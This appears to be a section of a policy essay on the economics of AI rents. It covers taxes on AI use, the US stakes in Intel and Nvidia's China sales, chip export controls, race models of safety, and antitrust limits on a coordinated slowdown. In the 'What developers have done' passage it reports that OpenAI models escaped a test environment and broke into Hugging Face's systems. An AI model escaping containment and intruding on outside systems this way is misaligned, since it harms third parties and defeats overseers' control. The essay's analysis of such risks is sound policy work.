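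Most recent American proposals would tax AI use instead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists a charge per token from the investor Mark Cuban, a 10% surcharge on token bills from DuckDuckGo's Gabriel Weinberg and a 3% tax on model revenue from Dario Amodei. The charge per token is the crudest. At the prices quoted earlier, a charge of $1 per million output tokens would add 4% to the price of Claude Opus 4.6 and 87% to that of MiniMax M2.5, which probably earns much less rent. Developers also decide how to split text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by splitting the same text into fewer tokens.

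A tax on revenue avoids both problems, but companies owe it whatever their costs. At 3%, OpenAI would have owed about $390 million for 2025, a year in which it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, through value-added tax (VAT). They would exempt business use so that companies don't avoid AI where it is the cheaper way to produce something.

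### The US government's shares in Intel and in chip sales

A government that buys shares at the market price captures no rent, since the price already includes the rents investors expect. It does get insurance, because if AI proves more profitable than investors expected and wages fall, the shares will gain value while income tax brings in less. To capture rent as well, the government has to get the shares for less than they are worth.

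In August 2025, the United States took about 10% of Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the board approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing, and a judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms.

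*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the value of the government's Intel shares fell from about $61 billion in June 2026 to $24 billion in early November. That is still far more than the $8.9 billion the government invested, but Intel has struggled to compete in AI chips, so the gain is weak evidence about how to tax companies that earn AI rents. The deal also changed the terms of a grant after Intel had won it, which may make other chipmakers less likely to trust the terms of future grants.

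The US government has also taken a share of chip sales to China. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips, and later that year Nvidia got permission to sell its more powerful H200 for a 25% cut. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50% (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

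With a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia could pay 25% of its revenue and still gain from each sale, whereas a company with a 20% margin would have stopped selling. But the arrangement has raised little money. The Commerce Department approved nearly 580,000 H200s, but an official said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), which would yield $600 million at 25%.

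Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, announced the halt on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump has since said he has thought about taking a stake in Nvidia itself, though Cameron reports that Trump had not yet raised the idea with the company.

### The windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

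Companies can also promise to share their rents through a windfall clause, which commits them in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford developed the idea in 2020 and proposed measuring the profit against world output. For example, a company might promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion a year at present. Nvidia, with an operating profit of about $310 billion a year at its latest pace, would owe nothing. A company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $160 billion.

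Such a promise costs a company little, because it will probably never have to pay, so the promise should hardly affect its decision to train the next model. But a company could avoid paying by reinvesting all its profit or moving it to an affiliate that never signed. It could also try to change the promise once payment seemed likely.

OpenAI had a version of this from 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, later investors had lower caps, and anything beyond the caps would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, a reorganisation replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26% and the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has since sold shares in its $122 billion funding round, which will have reduced the foundation's percentage unless the foundation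 also received new shares.

Suppose the caps had limited investors to $200 billion in total. The foundation's income then depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out.

| Total paid out to owners | Foundation's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $150bn | nothing | $39bn |
| $270bn | $70bn | $70bn |
| $1,000bn | $800bn | $260bn |

The foundation gains from the change if OpenAI does moderately well, but loses most if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the outcome a windfall clause is meant to cover. The foundation's right to extra shares would recover some of that loss.

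Investors had pushed for the change. SoftBank could have cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure past the end of 2025. This suggests a cap on very large profits can reduce investment after all, because investors who expect most AI companies to fail count on a few huge successes.

### If AI replaces most work

Korinek and Lockwood also consider what governments could tax if machines did nearly all valuable work. Taxes on wages would raise little, so they would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as taking a share

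t / (1 + t)

of wages, existing wealth and the income from assets that nobody can reproduce. At 50%, it takes a third. A government that can't tell rent from an ordinary return can therefore still collect part of the rent when its owner spends it.

This fails if the owners of AI reinvest almost everything. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. The tax applies to the capital itself as well as the income, so if the capital would otherwise grow 20% a year, the tax takes about a quarter of the growth. When they assume that people are less willing to postpone consumption, the rate rises to about 11%, which takes nearly two-thirds of the growth. They would tax any rent they could identify at close to 100%.

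The AI owner in this model spends the same share of its resources at any tax rate and can't move abroad, so the 4% is more a benchmark than a proposal. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

### When the rent leaves the country

Wossnig's model does account for payments abroad. It simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods, with every payment matched by a receipt. Robots operate inside the country and earn only a competitive return. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. Local businesses deduct this markup as a licence fee, so about 13% of national output leaves the country each period free of corporate tax.

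| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI rent | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on outgoing licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The foreign share is high because the AI's owner can spend its rent only on the country's assets. If the owner takes all the rent out of the country as goods, the foreign share falls to zero, but domestic investment is so much lower that output is at least a quarter lower. Taxing the rent also lowers output, by about a fifth, if the owner responds by supplying less AI, but revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate Wossnig tried.

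The ranking of policies stays the same when the markup varies from 10% to 40%, but much of the ranking follows from Wossnig's assumption that developers earn the rent and hardware earns only a competitive return. In 2026 most of the rent went to chipmakers, and Wossnig acknowledges that the developers' rent is a forecast. For now, a levy on AI revenue would mostly fall on money that developers owe to their suppliers or need for research.

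In Wossnig's model, a country that owns the AI keeps the rent, which makes wealth there more unequal, but it can tax its resident owners directly. Importing countries can't do that, and they also face profit shifting, in which a company reports its profit where tax is low. Suppose a developer's British subsidiary earns £40 million and pays £38 million of it to an affiliate abroad for the right to use the AI. At a tax rate of 25%, Britain collects £0.5 million instead of £10 million. In Wossnig's model, moving the servers abroad costs the importing country nothing, but moving the reported profit cuts its revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

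An international minimum tax of 15% was supposed to make profit shifting less rewarding. But in January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules. Countries can still charge the minimum on profits these companies report locally, but that doesn't help a country where they report almost none.

Importing countries can still collect VAT on subscriptions and tax AI revenue or outgoing licence fees, though treaties usually cap taxes on such fees well below 30%. The cost of a revenue tax may fall on local customers. After Britain introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. The US government also treats digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies, and Canada dropped its own in 2025 to keep trade talks going.

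Competition could keep more of the money in the country than any of these taxes. If open-weight models drive the markup to zero, customers keep the money they would have spent on it, but the government has no rent left to tax. Korinek and Vipra favour competition. According to *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an advocacy group's summary, they recommend data sharing and easier switching but no tax on rents.

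### Does the money give governments a reason to protect AI companies?

A government that shares in rents loses revenue when competition removes them. In the earlier example of three suppliers, the plants earned $9 in total until one owner bought them all, shut one and earned $17. A government that took half of this surplus in tax would collect $4.50 before the takeover and $8.50 after it, so blocking the takeover would cost it $4. The intelligence curse would make this revenue harder to give up, because the government would have few other taxpayers.

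The American deals have already created conflicts of this kind. The Commerce Department's lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. If the government bought a stake in Nvidia, it would own part of a company that its own Justice Department is investigating over the purchase of Hugging Face. A cut of chip sales to China also pays the government for approving exports it restricts for security reasons. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected in 2025 that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue".

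The sums are too small to make the United States dependent on them, since the federal government spends $600 million in less than an hour. Governments already tax every company's profits, and American authorities still sued Google. A stake in a single company is riskier than a general tax, because the government gains when that company beats its rivals. Governments can limit the danger by taxing all companies at the same rates, holding only non-voting shares across many of them, and saving the revenue in a fund, as Norway does. South Korea has the most immediate use for such a fund, because memory makers may soon pay a large share of the country's taxes.

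## What the distribution of rents means for safety governance

Taxes change who keeps the rents from AI. To make AI safer, a government also needs something it can count, inspect or withhold. Such controls are easier to apply when there are few suppliers, but those suppliers also tend to earn larger rents and may gain more power.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Weights and data are hard to control because anyone with a copy can make another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is a better target for regulation. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, large data centres are hard to hide, a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to others, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed.

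These companies earn rents because they have few rivals, which also makes it easier for governments to control who can buy their products. The Dutch government can keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China by refusing export licences to ASML. If five companies in five countries made such machines, ASML would earn less, and all five governments would have to agree to block the exports. New suppliers would therefore reduce both ASML's rent and government control over exports, whereas a tax on ASML's profits would take part of the rent without weakening that control.

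The United States has used this hold mainly against China, starting with broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Its policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it and has withdrawn most of it.

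In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that these sales won't delay any American order or exceed half the number of chips it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. These conditions give American customers priority, so they also determine who benefits when Nvidia charges less than the market would bear. Few H200s reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

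A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. However, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file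 monthly reports.

The controls seem to have limited the number of chips available to Chinese developers more than the quality of their models. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by less than a year. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up or served many more customers, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Export controls also create a rent for anyone who evades them. If a chip costs $40,000 outside China and is worth $60,000 to a Chinese buyer, a smuggler can spend up to $20,000 per chip on middlemen and false papers before losing money. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes $12 billion in reported deals, enough for 300,000 chips at $40,000 each, between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny because some of the chips may have gone to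 China. Unclear rules add to the problem. In May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that, though Trump officials dispute that the rules had a gap.

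Custom chips weaken any control that depends on Nvidia. They weaken control over manufacturing less, because TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips too, and the November rule gives foundries fewer ways to treat an unapproved designer's chip as exempt. Huawei is harder to control because Chinese factories make most of its processors. The controls have also given Huawei a protected home market and a strong reason to improve.

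Better algorithms weaken any limit stated as an amount of compute. The MIT group's estimate of a roughly 3.2-fold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models implies that in two years 760 H100s could do the work of about 7,800 today. Because the frontier also advances, a chip shortage can keep a developer behind its rivals for a long time, but it can only delay that developer in reaching a particular dangerous ability. Amodei, whose company has long campaigned for chip controls, wrote in June 2026 that these and transparency laws were not enough.

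### Do comfortable margins pay for safety?

Controls on chips affect who can build frontier models, but not how carefully they build them. One argument for tolerating rents is that a profitable company can afford to test for longer, turn away risky customers and delay a release. Banking offers some support for this argument. Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default, presumably because their owners had a valuable business to lose.

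The earlier example of a model that cost $5 billion shows how this might work in AI. A three-month delay for safety reasons costs about $1.3 billion if the model's monthly earnings halve every six months, and about $1.4 billion if they halve every twelve. The delay is no cheaper when rents last longer, but the developer can afford it because it still makes a profit of $2.3 billion. With the faster decline, the delay increases its loss from $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion.

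*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

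Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d. Gain and loss balance when

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n),

with s equal to 1 if the formula gives more than that.

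With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If a team then cuts safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which adds 0.002 to its expected payoff, and the extra risk subtracts the same amount. With only two teams, each would win half the time anyway, so the extra risk from the same cut lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The higher chance of winning can't outweigh that loss at any level of safety, so both teams choose full safety.

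| Chance of disaster when μ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

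Frontier AI looks most like the last column, since public benchmarks show who is ahead and several developers are within months of each other. But the percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with one winner, while real developers release new products every few months and can learn from a failure that isn't catastrophic. Safety work can also help a developer sell to businesses that want reliable software.

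In the model, teams cannot use their margins to pay for safety. Money matters only through e, which grows when the winner keeps more of the reward. The model therefore also fits the opposing view, that large expected rents drive the race. Korinek and Vipra observe that many companies entered the market when it was tiny and prices barely covered running costs, evidently because they expected enormous rewards later. They write that if those rewards really might be "astronomic", it is understandable that companies are racing.

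Having fewer developers may ease the pressure to race, but the winner also gains more. In the table's middle column, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 44% to 19% if e stays at 0.5, but only to 33% if e doubles. Sharing the rents reduces e without removing a competitor. A windfall clause would share them, as does Google's stake in Anthropic, which earns Google something even if Anthropic wins.

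### What developers have done

Developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety, and much of the work also improves their products. In July 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear lead over its competitors, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. In 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. The lead over competitors was evidently not enough to protect the team's budget, though OpenAI was also losing money.

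Anthropic's decisions in 2026 don't show a simple link between money and caution either. In February it raised $30 billion. The same month, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it replaced the commitment to pause in its safety policy with nonbinding goals. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes chief science officer Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet in April, after a quarter with an operating loss of $1.7 billion, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability.

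OpenAI also acted after a specific danger appeared. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the incident forced the company to pause model training. These cases suggest that developers will bear the cost of caution when a danger is concrete and embarrassing, even without comfortable profits. They are less willing to commit to it in advance.

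Anthropic's prospectus gives an economic reason to doubt that profits alone would produce enough caution. It describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the company is worth $2 trillion, lowering the disaster's probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to society but at most $2 billion to shareholders. Shareholders would therefore lose money on a $5 billion precaution that is worth twice its cost to society.

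Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only together with the rest of the industry. He also reads it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its AI research, the development that many safety researchers most want to slow. In a more specific statement elsewhere, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

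Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic will never have to keep such a conditional pledge, because some rival will always refuse. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The State of AI recounts that a departing employee called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. If Anthropic means the pledge, though, the main obstacle to slowing down is coordination rather than cost.

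### May developers agree to slow down?

Developers can profit from a pause if they all take part, even when pausing alone would lose them money. In the example with six-month halving, a developer that delays alone for three months loses $1.3 billion. If every developer stopped improving its models for three months, a model already on sale would keep earning $500 million a month. The extra $1.5 billion would turn its lifetime loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of $0.8 billion. The developers would still have to pay for the compute they had ordered, and their earnings from later models would be delayed. But the potential profit gives judges good reason to look closely at such an agreement, even if the motive is safety.

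Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They could condemn a pact among leading rivals to limit output outright.

Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust charges than it might seem. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to slow a technology can also be a way to avoid spending money on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay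 pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting the charge.

| Kind of cooperation | Probable treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing attacks, failures and test methods | Lawful if it leaves out prices, customers and release plans |
| Joint safety research | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
| Voluntary safety standards | Usually lawful if they don't serve to exclude rivals |
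| Jointly asking the government for a slowdown | Lawful |
| Agreeing to withhold models until they pass a common test | Uncertain; safer if the test is narrow and an outsider runs it |
| Agreeing on release dates or limits on training | Probably unlawful without an exemption |
| Obeying a law that requires a slowdown | Lawful |

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Three months earlier, a critic quoted in Scientific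 American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* had said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never accept one.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint uses the executives' own words (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and public approval of an essay is weak evidence of one, especially since the companies kept releasing better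 models that autumn.

Uncertainty about antitrust law probably also deters useful cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a main reason for not working together more. The agencies asked for advice on new guidelines in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

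Several think tanks responded by proposing "safe harbours", conditions under which companies could cooperate without fear of prosecution. The International Center for Law & Economics would protect most collaborations among companies whose combined market share is below 20%, and research collaborations among those below 25%. This would help small developers but not a group that included most of the leading ones. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) would presume joint research lawful unless it came close to a monopoly or duopoly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security, which fits the problem best if the agencies define safety narrowly.

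Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and favours structured safety talks instead. One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate among invited contributors, is that existing law can already recognise genuine and narrowly tailored safety cooperation. That is probably true of sharing test results, but much less certain for a pause.

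Official supervision would be safer than a broad antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A supervised pause could have a fixed end date and independent inspectors. The government could also require developers to cut their prices during the pause, which would remove much of the extra profit and show how much they wanted the pause for other reasons. None of this would bind Chinese developers. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a global pause isn't a viable policy.

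### Five policies and the aims they serve

| Policy | Effect on rents | Effect on misuse | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Lower for developers, perhaps higher for chipmakers | More risk, because users can remove safeguards | Spreads control over use to anyone with enough compute |
| Publicly owned compute | Little at first, and more demand for scarce chips | Depends on how the state screens users | Helps outsiders but gives the state a say |
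| Licensing | Higher for developers that get a licence | Less risk if the tests work | More for regulators and perhaps for large developers |
| Breaking up firms | Lower if it creates real competitors | More risk if it intensifies the race | Less for the largest companies |
| One state-backed project | Go to the state and its contractors | Less risk from outsiders | Concentrates control in a government |

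Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open weights in 2024, when he argued that they keep a few companies from controlling AI. Meta also had a commercial reason. Korinek and Vipra note that it earned its money from advertising, so giving away a model didn't undercut its main business. Their stronger economic argument is that copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so a price of zero lets everyone who values it use it. The main objection is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. Open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a developer that withholds a model like Mythos gives defenders only about half a year to prepare, and releasing frontier weights would eliminate that time.

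The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent advocate of publicly owned compute, has long campaigned for a national research cloud in the United States that would let universities study large models without asking a company for help. But public computers are much smaller than those of frontier developers. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the largest public AI computers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about half of one percent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A government that tried to match a frontier developer during a shortage would mostly pay more rent to Nvidia and the memory makers.

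Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. By the summer of 2026, the government was blocking releases although no such agency existed. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A licensing law would at least replace improvised decisions with published criteria.

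But licences have a fixed cost. If compliance costs $1 billion a year, it adds $0.10 per unit for a developer that sells 10 billion units and $0.50 for one that sells 2 billion. Large developers may also shape the rules. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls far weaker.

Licensing would also give the government a way to punish developers it dislikes. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic won its retaliation case in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld its designation as a supply-chain risk. Refusing would have been much harder if the president could also have withdrawn the company's licence.

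The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for separating layers of the AI industry, for example by keeping cloud providers out of their customers' businesses. That would stop Google from favouring its own models when it allocates chips. But separation can also raise prices. In Cournot's example, separate owners of essential inputs charged $8 or $9, while a merged owner charged $6. Splitting a developer into competing developers avoids this double markup but adds teams to the race, and in the model more teams usually mean less safety.

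A single state-backed project would have no domestic rival to beat, and it could guard its weights more closely than a company with millions of customers. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But such a project would still race against China, and announcing it publicly might make China speed up. A paper in Economic Policy warns that an economy dependent on one or two AI providers is exposed to errors and attacks at a single point of failure. The project would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a route to a coup, and its rents would go to the government, as oil rents did in states that became harder to democratise.

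Preventing misuse conflicts most directly with spreading power, because restricting a dangerous model to fewer holders makes those holders more powerful. Lowering rents conflicts with safety only when it is done through more competition at the frontier; a tax can take rents without adding a developer or releasing weights. Public compute reserved for independent testing avoids most of these conflicts, since it adds no frontier developer and gives regulators evidence that doesn't come from the companies. The testers would still need access to closed models, which developers can refuse unless the law requires it.
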